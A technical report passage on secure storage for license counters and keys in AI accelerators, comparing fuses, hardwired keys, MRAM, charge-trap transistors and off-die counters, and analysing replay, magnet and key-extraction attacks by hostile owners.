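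Like version counters, revocation bits need extra copies instead of an error-correcting code. Burning them also requires authorization, because an attacker who revoked every key would leave the chip with no firmware it could accept.

Revocation works well when the owner wants protection from a thief, but badly when the owner has the stolen key, because the owner can refuse the update that would burn the bit, as with the minimum firmware version. An owner with a stolen license-signing key could also sign new licenses, and would have no reason to contact the issuer again. The maker can burn the revocation bit in chips that have not yet left the factory, but chips that hostile owners already have would keep accepting the stolen key.

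### Reading fuses under a microscope

Writing an eFuse or antifuse changes it physically, and the change can be visible. Khan shows electron-microscope images of both types from a 14-nanometer FinFET process, in which written bits look different from unwritten ones. The technique, voltage contrast, works because conducting and isolated structures differ in brightness under the electron beam. Khan was promoting a rival memory that stores trapped charge and is reportedly much harder to read, but the images are direct evidence about fuses. Smaller nodes probably offer eFuses little protection, because the cells shrink much less than the surrounding logic.

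CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the package from Caliptra's threat model. It still asks chipmakers to cover the fuses with enough metal shielding that reading them this way destroys the chip, and it gives the highest priority to preventing extraction that leaves the chip working.

When the seed is scrambled, an attacker needs the obfuscation key as well as a microscope image of the fuses. If that key is part of the design, an attacker who extracts it once can use it on every chip of the same type, so scrambling adds much more difficulty to the first extraction than to later ones. CHIPS Alliance prefers to derive the obfuscation key with a physical unclonable function, a circuit that generates it from tiny manufacturing differences between transistors. The key is then different in every chip, and no copy is stored in the fuses.

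A different seed in every chip limits the damage further. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends unique secrets so that scanning one circuit does not unlock many others. If reading a seed destroys the chip, an owner who wanted 10,000 identities would have to destroy 10,000 accelerators. The stolen identities would not unlock the owner's other accelerators, which have their own locked seeds. They would mainly help software imitate a chip, for example to send false reports about how much a data center has computed. Microscope readout is therefore a greater threat to schemes that rely on chips' reports than to those in which each chip checks its own license.

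The danger would be greater if the issuer and the chip shared a secret key, because anyone who read it could forge licenses. Petrie proposes this arrangement for some backup circuits, with 256-bit keys in antifuses, in case quantum computers break the main signature method. But forged licenses would be useless for a chip that the extraction has destroyed, so an attacker would have to read the key without damaging the chip or steal the issuer's copy.

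### Public keys built into the circuit

A chip that only checks licenses does not need to store a secret. Petrie's main design, an off-switch made of thousands of small security blocks spread across the accelerator, contains only the public key used to check the issuer's signature, while the issuer keeps the matching private key. However, without a secret, the chip cannot prove its identity or sign reports about itself.

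Petrie builds the public key into the circuit as mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents depend on the pattern of one of the chip's masks. Petrie prefers this to antifuses because nobody can then write the wrong key after manufacturing, by accident or on purpose. The protection against microscopes comes from using a public key, and would be just as good if the key were in fuses.

Hardwiring also suits a design with so many blocks. If each of 10,000 blocks had its own fuses for a 384-bit hash, the chip would need 3.84 million fuses, more than 20 times the capacity of eMemory's largest N3P memory. The blocks could all read one shared set of fuses, but an attacker could then concentrate on that set or on the wires leading from it.

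The drawback is that a hardwired key is permanent. If the private key leaks, every chip with the matching public key will accept forged licenses for as long as it works, and the maker needs at least one new mask to change the key in new chips. With fuses, the factory can change the key from one day to the next at almost no cost. Fuses would help less with chips already sold, because an owner who has the stolen key can refuse to burn the revocation bit.

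Petrie's countermeasures mainly protect the private key. The issuer would keep it in hardware security modules, and several independent parties would have to cooperate to sign a license. Suppose that three parties each hold a key, that a license needs signatures from any two, and that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen during the chips' lifetime. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is about 0.03%. The parties could also still sign licenses if one key were lost, which matters because, as Petrie notes, destroying all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips.

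Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key affects only part of the supply. With hardwired keys, each batch would need its own version of a mask. A maker that wanted many small batches would do better to put the hash in fuses and lock it at the factory, although this risks a programming error that Petrie's design avoids.

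## Rewritable memory on the logic die: MRAM and charge-trap transistors

A usage meter that saves its count every minute needs 2.6 million bits of write-once memory but only 59 bits of rewritable memory. Flash could hold those 59 bits, but no manufacturer appears to offer it on the processes that accelerators use. MRAM, which stores bits magnetically among the wiring layers, is in production on older nodes and is moving toward the leading edge. Charge-trap transistors are ordinary logic transistors that can also store data. They need no new manufacturing steps but have no obvious supplier.

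### How a magnetic bit works

An MRAM cell has a transistor and a magnetic tunnel junction, a pillar a few tens of nanometers wide in the wiring above the transistor. The pillar contains two magnetic layers separated by about a nanometer of magnesium oxide. One, the pinned layer, has a fixed magnetic direction. The other, the free layer, can point the same way or the opposite way, and its direction stores the bit.

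To read the bit, the chip applies a small voltage and measures how much current tunnels through the oxide. Each electron's spin makes it a tiny magnet, and more electrons get through when the two layers are magnetized in the same direction. If the resistance is 5,000 ohms in that state and 10,000 ohms in the other, a read voltage of 0.1 volts drives 20 microamperes in the first state and 10 microamperes in the second.

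Writing uses a larger current through the same pillar. To align the two layers' magnetizations, the chip sends electrons from the pinned layer into the free layer. The pinned layer filters the electrons by spin, so most of those that emerge match its direction, and they twist the free layer's magnetization until it flips. To make the magnetizations opposite, the chip reverses the current. Electrons whose spins match the pinned layer then pass into it easily, while the others bounce back and twist the free layer's magnetization the other way. Engineers call this effect spin-transfer torque.

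A flash cell loses its data when electrons leak through its oxide. In MRAM, electrons can cross the oxide without changing the bit, so the oxide can be ten times thinner and the chip needs only about 1 volt to write.

### How long a magnetic bit lasts

Heat constantly jostles the free layer, and occasionally a jolt is large enough to turn it over. The average time before this happens is

τ = τ₀ exp(Δ), with Δ = E/kT

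where E is the energy barrier between the two directions, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and τ₀ is about 1 nanosecond.

With Δ = 40, τ is 2.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.5 years. This is far too short for a license record, because each bit would have a 49% chance of flipping within five years. With Δ = 60, τ is 1.1 × 10¹⁷ seconds, or 3.6 billion years.

These lifetimes depend strongly on temperature. A bit with Δ = 60 at 27 °C has Δ = 48 at 100 °C, and its average lifetime falls to about 29,000 years. A 59-bit number left alone for five years at 100 °C has about a 1% chance of an error. The chip can correct such errors with a standard error-correcting code, which works for counters in rewritable memory because the chip can update the check bits along with the count.

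Soldering is a harsher test because the assembler heats the finished package to about 260 °C to attach it to a board. At that temperature, Δ falls from 60 to 34 even if the barrier stays the same, and the average lifetime is about five days. But heat also weakens magnetism, which shrinks the barrier. If the barrier shrinks by a third, Δ is about 22.5 and the average lifetime is six seconds.

To survive six passes through the soldering oven, with half a minute near the peak each time, and lose no more than one bit in a million, a chip needs a Δ of about 40 at 260 °C. That corresponds to 71 at room temperature, or more if we account for the magnetism weakening as it heats up.

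### Why stable bits are harder to write

A higher barrier makes a bit harder to flip by accident, and also harder to flip on purpose. In a simple model, the current needed to turn the free layer over is

I = (4e/ħ)(α/η)E

where e is the charge of an electron, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, α measures how quickly the layer's magnetic motion dies away and η is the efficiency of the torque. With typical values of α = 0.01 and η = 0.5, a bit with Δ = 60 at room temperature needs 30 microamperes, and one with Δ = 71 needs 36. Switching within tens of nanoseconds takes more. Even so, the current is a few hundred times smaller than the 10 milliamperes that opened the eFuse of 2002.

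The write current also wears out the cell because it puts a voltage across the thin oxide, which eventually breaks down like the insulator of an antifuse. A cell with better retention needs more write current, so it survives fewer writes.

A designer can make MRAM easier to write by giving up some retention. TSMC's *MRAM* describes a 22-nanometer memory from 2019 that kept its data through six soldering passes and for well over ten years at 150 °C. A faster version with smaller junctions could not keep its data through soldering, but it took only slightly more than 30 nanoseconds to write at −40 °C, where writing is hardest because Δ is highest.

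Better materials reduce the trade-off. *Advancing Automotive Memory* (Nenni, 2026) describes an 8-nanometer MRAM whose developers adjusted the pinned layer to balance the two write directions and made the torque more efficient. Write and retention error rates both fell below one in a million.

A licensed accelerator's rewritable memory might not need to retain data through soldering, because the factory can burn the keys into fuses and the counters can start from zero after assembly. The chip must initialize the counters only once, or the owner could clear them by repeating the process. A single fuse, burned right after the first initialization, can prevent this.

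### Building memory among the wires

The factory builds the junctions after the transistors, at temperatures the wiring can tolerate, which avoids flash's problems with fins and thick oxides. The junctions also need only a low write voltage, so the chip doesn't need a large charge pump. STMicroelectronics says memories of this kind need 3 to 10 extra masks, compared with 15 to 20 for flash. On an 80-mask process, 3 to 10 extra masks would add 4% to 13% to the patterning steps.

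Building the junctions at a leading-edge node is still difficult. When the factory etches the pillars, some of the removed metal can land on their sides and short-circuit the two magnetic layers. Nenni reports that this risk grew as the 8-nanometer cell shrank to 0.017 square micrometers. The factory then adds wiring layers above the junctions. Each layer exposes the junctions to more heat, and advanced chips have more of these layers. The heat can narrow the gap between the two resistances until the chip misreads bits, so the developers of the 8-nanometer cell changed the composition of the free layer to withstand it.

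### MRAM as a usage meter

TSMC qualified its 16-nanometer MRAM for a million writes, with fewer than one chip in a million failing. A meter that saved every minute for five years could stay within that limit by spreading its writes over three locations, at about 880,000 each. Holding a 59-bit count in each location would take 177 bits, plus check bits. A planned successor would have 100 times the endurance, according to *ISSCC 2026*, a conference report by Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026). A meter could then save to a single location every two seconds for five years.

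Endurance is therefore easy to provide. The harder problem is that rewritable memory can go down as well as up. A burned fuse stays burned whatever the software does, but an MRAM counter is only as trustworthy as the circuit that writes it. Firmware should not be able to write to the counter's addresses at all. It should only be able to ask a fixed circuit for one more step:

1. The circuit reads the three locations, checks their check bits and takes the highest valid count.
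2. It adds one and writes the result over the oldest count.
3. It reads the new count back.
4. If the count is correct, the circuit grants another minute of work.

If the owner cuts the power during step 2, the newest completed count is still intact in another location, and the circuit has not yet granted the minute. An honest operator loses at most a minute per outage, compared with up to 24 hours with a write-once meter that uses daily quotas.

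The factory's test circuits need the same restriction. Engineers normally want to write any pattern to a memory when testing it, and an owner who could reactivate the test mode could set the counter to zero. An owner might also disturb the voltage at the right instant to make the circuit misread the count as a lower number, add one and store the result.

Fuses could limit the damage from a successful attack on the MRAM. If the chip burned one fuse for each week of work, it could stop running whenever the MRAM count was lower than the burned fuses implied. An attacker would then recover at most a week of use at a time. Five years of work would take about 260 fuses.

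### Magnets and ovens

A strong magnet can change MRAM bits from outside the package. A field that opposes a bit's direction lowers its barrier, roughly according to

Δ(H) = Δ(1 − H/Hₖ)²

where H is the applied field and Hₖ is the field that would flip the bit without any help from heat. At a fifth of Hₖ, a bit with Δ = 60 drops to 38, and its average lifetime falls from 3.6 billion years to 18 months.

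TSMC's 22-nanometer MRAM tolerated magnetic fields of more than 1,100 oersteds, or 0.11 tesla, for ten years with no more than one flipped bit in a million. With a magnetic shield in the package, it withstood 0.35 tesla from a disc magnet for about 80 hours. Both results are for 25 °C, and bits flip more easily when hot. Data centers rarely have such strong fields. A wire carrying 1,000 amperes, roughly what a large accelerator draws, produces only 0.02 tesla one centimeter away.

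But the owner of a licensed chip can buy a strong magnet cheaply, and a shield that stops one magnet may not stop a larger one. A uniform field pushes every bit the same way, so it could reset a simple binary counter to all zeros. To guard against this, the designer can store each bit in two cells that hold opposite values. The magnet would then leave both cells with the same value, which the chip can detect as invalid.

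Heating the chip in an oven could also scramble the bits, especially in a version that loses its data during soldering. In either case, the chip must treat an unreadable counter as exhausted and stop. The owner then gains nothing from the attack, but a saboteur with a magnet could disable someone else's accelerators. The issuer would need a way to restore those chips, for example from the weekly fuses.

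### MRAM production in late 2026

Samsung began mass production of embedded MRAM on a 28-nanometer process in March 2019 (Samsung, 2019). Most commercial versions still use processes near that size. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) puts the main suppliers' products in the 20-nanometer class and describes TSMC and NXP's 16-nanometer chips as very recent.

NXP, a Dutch maker of car chips, uses the 16-nanometer memory in its S32K5 controller. NXP (2025) says the memory writes more than 15 times as fast as embedded flash, and it planned to send customers the first samples of the controller in the third quarter of 2025. Ahmad and colleagues report that TSMC's latest 16-nanometer test chip keeps its data through soldering and supports 20 years of storage at 150 °C.

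TSMC reached this point later than planned. In 2020 it expected to begin early production of 16-nanometer MRAM at the end of 2021, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC offers 22nm RRAM taking MRAM on to 16nm*. In its 2022 annual report, TSMC expected the automotive version to qualify in 2023, but it qualified in 2025.

Samsung has reached a smaller node, 8 nanometers. Mertens (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process* that the company's yields are good enough for mass production. The memory writes 62.5% faster than Samsung's 14-nanometer version but is only 11.5% denser, short of the 30% Samsung had forecast.

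Accounts conflict on when Samsung plans to start producing 5-nanometer MRAM. Mertens's headline gives the end of 2027, but the text gives the end of 2026. The later date fits better with Samsung's own roadmap, in which the company promised 14-nanometer MRAM by 2024, 8-nanometer by 2026 and 5-nanometer by 2027 (Samsung, 2023). It also fits better with a Korean newspaper's report from June that Samsung had secured the key technology for a 5-nanometer cell (cited in Wang, 2026). A company at that stage is unlikely to be in mass production six months later.

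TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that it had begun work on 12-nanometer and 5-nanometer MRAM for cars, sensors and AI devices outside data centers. According to MRAM-Info's *Embedded MRAM*, the 5-nanometer work belongs to TSMC's first European design center.

| Manufacturer | Node | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 28 nm | In production since 2019 | Samsung |
| TSMC | 22 nm | In production | MRAM-Info |
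| GlobalFoundries | 22 nm | Available for cars; rated for 500,000 writes | MRAM-Info |
| TSMC | 16 nm | Qualified for cars in 2025 | TSMC |
| Samsung | 14 nm | Development finished by mid-2024 | MRAM-Info |
| TSMC | 12 nm | In development | TSMC |
| Samsung | 8 nm | Development finished in 2026 | Mertens |
| Samsung | 5 nm | Planned for 2027 | Samsung |
| TSMC | 5 nm | In development | TSMC |

At least one AI chip already uses Samsung's 8-nanometer MRAM. In May 2026 the design company SEMIFIVE and the Chinese chip company ICY Tech announced that they had taped it out, meaning they had sent the finished design to the factory. Semicon Leaders Asia's *SEMIFIVE and ICY Tech Achieve 8nm eMRAM Edge AI SoC Tape-Out* (2026) describes the chip as a processor for robots, cars and PCs that runs models of up to 2 billion parameters without a network connection. It is much smaller than a data-center accelerator,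 but it puts MRAM and AI logic on the same die.

### The gap to accelerator nodes

The newest AI accelerators use 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes. TSMC's qualified MRAM is on a 16-nanometer process, and the 10-, 7- and 5-nanometer generations lie in between. TSMC began making 16-nanometer logic in 2015, and MRAM came ten years later. Samsung's 5-nanometer MRAM would arrive about seven years after its 5-nanometer logic. With the same seven-year lag, TSMC's 3-nanometer process, in volume production since 2022, would get MRAM in about 2029, when the most advanced accelerators will probably have moved to newer nodes.

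An accelerator designer could close the gap by using an older process. Samsung is looking for more 5-nanometer customers because orders for HBM4 memory and NVIDIA inference chips have filled its 4-nanometer lines through 2027, according to *Samsung pitches 5nm as HBM4, Nvidia orders push 4nm lines to full capacity* by Wang (2026). But a 5-nanometer accelerator would compete with 2-nanometer ones, and few buyers would give up that much performance for a better usage meter.

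Adding MRAM to a 3-nanometer process would instead require a manufacturer to

- choose a level in the wiring with enough vertical room for the pillars, probably one of the upper levels, where the wires are larger and fewer hot steps follow;
- install equipment to deposit and etch magnetic metals, and keep those metals away from the transistors;
- adjust the junctions to survive the remaining wiring steps;
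- test the memory over years of simulated use, at high temperatures and in magnetic fields.

The accelerator designer would then pay for the extra masks on every wafer and risk losing whole dies to faults in the added layers. TSMC's smallest 16-nanometer MRAM configuration holds 8 megabits, about 16,000 times what licensing needs, and covers roughly half a square millimeter, so the obstacle, as with flash, is the cost of the process changes rather than the area.

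MRAM is more likely to reach accelerators as a denser replacement for SRAM, which holds their working data, than as storage for counters and keys. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Ahmad and colleagues report that one common type of SRAM cell shrank by only 2% between TSMC's 5-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes, while logic shrank by 40%. To replace it, TSMC is studying a newer kind of MRAM in which the write current flows beside the junction, which reduces wear on the oxide. A version that TSMC showed in 2025 made the cell 48% smaller and cut the switching current by 25%.

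If accelerators adopted such a memory, license counters could be made with the same manufacturing steps. But working memory needs fast writes more than long retention, so the manufacturer might choose a low energy barrier. The counters would then need larger, more stable junctions in a separate part of the die.

TSMC has also presented MRAM as a possible replacement for eFuses and other configuration memory, on a slide described in *TSMC shows its eMRAM technology roadmap* (Mertens, 2021). This use is much closer to licensing, but there is little commercial pressure to make the change because cheap, qualified antifuses are on sale for 3-nanometer chips.

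### Charge-trap transistors

A charge-trap transistor, or CTT, is an ordinary logic transistor used as a memory cell. It stores electrons in the traps that make hafnium-based insulators a poor choice for floating-gate memory. As in flash, the charge raises the threshold voltage, and the chip reads the bit by comparing the transistor's current with a reference current.

Khan found that heat makes this charge stay in place. At room temperature, electrons mostly enter shallow traps and soon escape. Deep traps hold them for years but fill very slowly. To write a bit, the chip puts about 2 volts on the gate and 1.3 to 1.6 volts across the channel. The current heats the channel, to more than 250 °C in some test devices, and the deep traps fill within milliseconds. When the pulse ends, the transistor cools in nanoseconds, before the electrons can escape. Writing took about 4 milliwatts on a 22-nanometer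 process, a fifth of what an eFuse on the same process needed.

The cells would lose less than a quarter of their charge in ten years at 125 °C, according to projections from high-temperature tests of 14-nanometer transistors. The time for a given loss is proportional to exp(Eₐ/kT), where Eₐ is the energy an electron needs to escape, here 1.85 electronvolts. At 85 °C, the charge would last about 400 times as long. If the formula still holds at 260 °C, a quarter of the charge would leak away in about six minutes, which is long enough for several passes through a soldering oven.

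Erasing was harder at first, because a negative voltage on the gate removed less than half of the charge even after a second. The leftover charge built up, and 14-nanometer cells became unreadable after about 15 cycles. Khan solved this by heating the transistor during erasure too, passing a current through the silicon beneath the gate. This removed all the charge within a millisecond, and 14-nanometer cells then lasted more than 10,000 cycles. The current could also shift the metal of the transistor's contacts, the same effect that opens an eFuse, so Khan switched to alternating current. A microscope showed no damage after 10,000 cycles.

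Khan also tested 7-nanometer transistors but published less about them. The cycling results cover about 3,000 cycles and show no sign of failure. The ten-year retention figure comes from the 14-nanometer devices.

Even 3,000 cycles would be enough for licensing. A meter that saved its count every hour would need 15 locations, or 885 bits, and one that saved every minute would need 876 locations, or about 52,000 bits. Each erasable cell uses five transistors, so the larger meter would take about 260,000, a tiny share of the billions on an accelerator. The chip would have to write each new count before erasing an old one, or a power cut between the two steps could leave it with no count.

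As with MRAM, a control circuit would have to stop the count from going down. An owner could also bake the chip to drain the charge. Khan's one-time-programmable version offers some protection because it stores each bit in a pair of transistors, only one of which holds charge. Baking could make the two look alike, but it would not reverse the bit by moving the charge from one to the other.

CTTs could also store keys. Before any data is written to them, they could serve as a physical unclonable function. In tests on 59 chips, the differences between transistors were close to ideally random.

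The main obstacle is finding a supplier. Khan developed the technology at IBM and GlobalFoundries, and by 2020 a one-time-programmable product on a 14-nanometer process was in commercial use. But GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometer process in 2018, and no company appears to sell rewritable CTT memory for a leading-edge process.

A chip designer could try to develop charge-trap memory alone, since the transistors are already there. However, manufacturers regard charge trapping as a fault and tune their processes to reduce it. They do not guarantee how much charge a transistor will trap, or that this amount will stay the same when they later adjust the process. The designer would therefore have to measure retention and endurance on each new process, ideally with the manufacturer's help. This would still be much less work than adding magnetic layers to the wiring.

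### Resistive, phase-change and ferroelectric memory

Resistive memory, or RRAM, works like an antifuse that can be reset. One voltage forms a conducting filament through a thin oxide, and another breaks it. TSMC sells RRAM as a cheaper alternative to MRAM. Its 22-nanometer version passed tests of 100,000 writes in 2025, enough for a meter that updates every hour using one memory location, or every minute using 27. A 12-nanometer version qualified for consumer products the same year. TSMC began developing a 6-nanometer version in 2024, which would bring rewritable memory to the 7-nanometer family. That family is still several years behind the processes used for the main accelerators.

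Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a small piece of alloy between a crystal that conducts well and a glass that conducts poorly. STMicroelectronics has put it in 28-nanometer car controllers, while TSMC describes its work as exploratory. In ferroelectric memory, a voltage moves charged atoms in a crystal between two stable positions, which takes very little energy. Some forms of hafnium oxide, a material leading-edge factories already use, behave this way, but the ferroelectric memories on sale use other crystals and much older processes.

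## Storage outside the logic die and the replay problem

A designer who cannot put rewritable memory on the logic die can put it on a separate die, either in the same package or on the board. Memory chips made on older processes are cheap and can endure as many writes as licensing needs. The difficulty is securing the connection to the logic die, because the owner can tap its wires or attach a different memory to them. NVIDIA's accelerators already keep some of their state outside the GPU die.

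### Where NVIDIA's cards keep their settings and versions

According to Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs store settings such as whether to correct memory errors. Each setting has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value, which applies after it. The GPU keeps the persistent values in a memory called InfoROM.

Despite its name, InfoROM is rewritable. NVIDIA's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo* describes it as flash memory on the board. It also holds the board's part number and running totals of memory errors. Software can verify its contents with checksums, but these catch only accidental damage, since an owner who changes the data can calculate a new checksum. NVIDIA has not published the full format, so some of the data may also be signed, but an owner could still replay an old signed copy.

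Petrie infers that the H100 has secure non-volatile memory from one sentence in a product brief, where NVIDIA (2024) credits rollback protection to "the CEC device", which checks the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a notice about the previous generation of cards, calls the CEC an external chip and identifies it as Microchip's CEC1712. NVIDIA does not name the part used on the H100, but it reserves the same two addresses for it as on the earlier cards, on the bus that links the card's chips, so it is almost certainly a separate chip there too.

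The CEC1712 has little storage of its own. Microchip's *CEC1712 Cryptographic Embedded Controller* lists 288 bytes (2,304 bits) of OTP memory and 64 bytes of battery-backed memory. The chip loads its program from external flash. Mouser's *Microchip Technology CEC1712 Cryptographic Embedded Controller* (2021), a distributor's page, lists a monotonic counter but doesn't explain how the chip stores it. The counter is most likely in OTP memory, because a battery-backed counter would be lost if someone removed the battery.

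The GPU die also has some rollback protection. For the A16, an Ampere card, NVIDIA (2023) lists rollback protection under both the GPU's own root of trust and the CEC, while only the CEC can revoke keys or report which firmware is running. When CEC1712 chips ran short, NVIDIA sold Ampere cards without them, which kept their rollback protection. The GPUs on those cards must have recorded the minimum firmware version without the CEC, most likely in fuses.

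The evidence for Hopper is similar. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an identity key fused onto the GPU. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out downgrading Hopper system firmware from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. A fuse or a record in the CEC could enforce this restriction, or it could be only a support policy.

This evidence doesn't show that the GPU die has secure rewritable memory, because it fits a simpler arrangement in which keys and minimum versions are in fuses on the die and everything rewritable is in other chips. Petrie's conclusion holds for the card as a whole. But a license record would have to go either in spare fuses, which Petrie guesses might number in the tens or hundreds, or in a chip that the owner can unsolder.

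### How an old copy reset a passcode counter

A researcher at the University of Cambridge carried out a replay attack on the iPhone 5c. The phone made its user wait after several wrong passcodes, and could erase its data after ten. It encrypted its storage with the help of a key inside the processor, so an attacker had to try passcodes on the phone itself. But it recorded the number of wrong attempts in a separate flash chip.

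Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, saved a copy of the phone's NAND chip contents, tried six passcodes and then restored the copy. The phone then allowed six more attempts, as if none had been made. Each round took about 90 seconds. There are 10,000 four-digit passcodes, so finding the right one would take at most 1,667 rounds, or about 40 hours. Preparing several copies of the chip in advance would halve that. The parts cost less than $100. A few months earlier, the director of the FBI had told reporters that the method did not work.

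The encryption did not prevent the replay, because the restored data was genuine. The main obstacle was an undocumented connection between the two chips, which took considerable work to understand but did not depend on a secret key. Skorobogatov called such defenses closer to obscurity than to well-planned security.

A licensed accelerator that relied on ordinary flash would be an easier target than the phone. An attacker had to restore the phone's flash once for every six guesses, but would have to restore the accelerator's only once every 4.8 days under Petrie's sample license. An owner with 10,000 identical boards would also have to work out the method only once.

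### A memory chip that can prove its count

One of Skorobogatov's suggested remedies is challenge-response authentication, in which the memory has to answer a question that is different each time. To support a counter, the memory chip needs some logic and a secret key K that it shares with the processor. The processor can derive K from the seed in its fuses, so it needs no extra storage. Reading the counter takes three steps:

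1. The processor sends the memory chip a nonce.
2. The memory chip replies with its count, the nonce and a code, HMAC(K, nonce, count).
3. The processor calculates the same code and accepts the count only if the two match.

Suppose that the count is 40 and the owner supplies license 41:

1. The processor sends a request to raise the count from 40 to 41, with a code calculated from K and those numbers.
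2. The memory chip checks the code and confirms that its count is still 40. It then stores 41.
3. The processor reads the counter again, with a new nonce, and accepts the license only if the count is 41.

The nonce protects the issuer, because without it the owner could answer every read by replaying an old response. The owner gains nothing from a higher count, so the code on each increment mainly protects the owner from malicious software that would otherwise raise the counter until the chip refuses every license.

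This method moves the problem from the data to the pairing of the two chips. In common designs, the memory chip accepts its first key without authentication, so the maker has to write that key before the board leaves the factory. The processor must also refuse to pair a second time, or the owner could attach a new memory chip whose count is 0. A fuse that the factory burns after pairing can enforce this. However, a faulty memory chip then disables the accelerator until the maker repairs it.

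If an owner replaces a paired memory chip, the new chip cannot give valid replies because it does not have K. The owner would have to extract K from the original chip, which may be easier than attacking the processor, since an ordinary memory chip has little protection against someone who opens it. The owner must repeat the extraction for each board unless the maker uses the same key on all of them, in which case one extraction is enough.

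The owner can also block the connection, so the processor must do no licensed work until it receives a valid reply. If the owner lets an increment through but blocks the reply, the processor cannot determine whether the count is 40 or 41 and must do a fresh read before it does anything else.

### Flash chips with built-in counters

PCs and accelerator cards load their first firmware from a small flash chip called serial flash. Some serial flash chips include replay-protected monotonic counters, which work much as described above. These chips usually have four 32-bit counters, each with a 256-bit key that the host can write only once. At each power-up, the host and the flash chip derive a temporary key from the permanent one.

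A 32-bit counter can count to about 4.3 billion, so wear is the more practical limit. Flash can set single bits quickly but has to erase them in large blocks. A chip can therefore record each increment by setting one more bit, which is called a thermometer code, and erase the block only when it is full. A 4-kilobyte block of 32,768 bits that survives 100,000 erasures could record about 3.3 billion increments, over a thousand times as many as a meter needs to save every minute for five years. An increment typically takes around a millisecond, or tens of milliseconds when it triggers an erasure.

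Replacing the start-up firmware memory on an accelerator board with a serial flash chip that has counters would be a modest change to the board. NVIDIA (2022) lists an 8-megabit memory for this firmware on the H100 card, and the flash chip could do the same job. The processor would need new read-only code or firmware to use the counters.

Phone storage chips have a related feature, the replay-protected memory block, which stores data as well as a count. Each write request contains the new data, the current write count and a code calculated with the shared key. The storage chip accepts the request only if the count is right, and then adds one to its count. A replayed request fails because it contains an old count. Each read request includes a nonce, which prevents an old response from being replayed. An accelerator could keep its whole license record in such a block, without a separate counter.

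Phones use NAND flash, which is denser than the type in most serial flash chips but wears out sooner. According to Skorobogatov, each location lasts a few thousand rewrites. If each save of a usage meter took a 16-kilobyte page, saving every minute for five years would write 43 gigabytes. That would fill an 8-gigabyte chip about five times, which is harmless if the chip spreads the writes evenly.

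In 2020 the storage company Western Digital disclosed a weakness in how systems use these blocks. An attacker on the connection could change the block's state without the trusted software detecting it, for example by holding back a valid write request and delivering it later. The codes and counts are still valid, because the request is genuine and the storage chip has not seen it before. As with a blocked increment, the processor can guard against this by reading the block after any write that appears to fail.

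### Apple's Secure Storage Component

Apple also keeps its secure counters on a separate chip, even though it designs phone processors for leading-edge nodes and sells them in very large numbers. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that the Secure Enclave, the part of the processor that guards passcodes and keys, has no non-volatile storage for such data. Older devices used an EEPROM, an ordinary rewritable memory chip. Only the Secure Enclave was wired to access it, but the EEPROM had no security features of its own.

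With the A12 processor, Apple replaced the EEPROM with the Secure Storage Component, a chip with its own read-only code, random number generator, unique key and tamper detection. It communicates with the Secure Enclave over an encrypted and authenticated link. Since late 2020 it has also had "counter lockboxes", each of which protects a secret that the phone needs to unlock its data:

1. The Secure Enclave sends a value derived from the user's passcode and the processor's unique key.
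2. The storage component adds one to the lockbox's 8-bit counter.
3. If the counter now exceeds the permitted number of attempts, the component erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise, it checks the value. If it is correct, the component releases the secret and resets the counter to 0.

The component counts each attempt before checking it, so an attacker who cuts the power during the check still uses up an attempt. A licensed chip likewise burns a fuse before granting a quota.

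The component suits Apple's purpose better than it suits licensing. If a thief replaces it, the secret is gone and the data stays locked. Licensing has to guard against the accelerator's owner, who would want to replace the memory because doing so erases only a record of past use. An accelerator must therefore be designed not to work without its original component. It would also need a longer counter that never resets, since an 8-bit counter stops at 255.

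### Intel's counters and the ROTE alternative

Intel faced the replay problem with SGX, a processor feature that runs programs in protected areas of memory called enclaves. An enclave can seal its data and store it on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner can replace it with an older copy. Intel therefore offered monotonic counters, stored in flash memory outside the processor package.

In *ROTE* (2017), Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues measured these counters on several PCs. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about a million writes, which a program could reach in a few days of continuous use. A usage meter would take about two years to wear out the memory if it saved every minute and over a century if it saved every hour, so the counters would be good enough for hourly saves. The researchers also warned that an attacker might be able to copy and restore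 the flash, as in the iPhone demonstration.

Their alternative uses no non-volatile counter. Several machines remember each other's counts in protected memory:

1. Before an enclave saves new data, it raises its counter and sends the new value to the other machines.
2. Each of them stores the value and confirms it.
3. When enough machines have confirmed, the enclave seals its data together with the new value.
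4. After a restart, the enclave asks the group for its latest value and rejects any data with a lower one.

If an attacker may control up to f machines and up to u machines may be unreachable, the group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines, and each step needs responses from f + u + 1 of them. Any two sets of that size share at least f + 1 machines, so at least one honest machine that confirmed the last update also answers the query. With f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four machines and needs three responses. On a fast local network, an update took 1 to 2 milliseconds.

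ROTE suits a company whose machines rarely all fail at once. The owner of a licensed data center can cut power to every machine at the same time, leaving none with a reliable count. Preventing this would require at least one machine outside the owner's control, which amounts to renewing licenses online. Accelerators within a data center could still use ROTE to preserve each other's allowances when one crashes.

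The table compares these options as storage for a license counter. The speeds for flash chips are typical values.

| Storage | Main exposure | Time per update | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serial flash | Restoring an old copy | About 1 ms, more with an erasure | About 100,000 erasures per block |
| Serial flash with counters | Pairing; extracting the key from the memory chip | About 1 ms, more with an erasure | Up to billions of increments |
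| Replay-protected block in phone storage | The same, and delayed write requests | A few ms | At most 4.3 billion writes |
| Apple's Secure Storage Component | Opening the component | Not published | Not published |
| Intel SGX counters | Possibly copying the flash | 80–250 ms | About a million writes |
| ROTE | Restarting every machine together | 1–2 ms | None |

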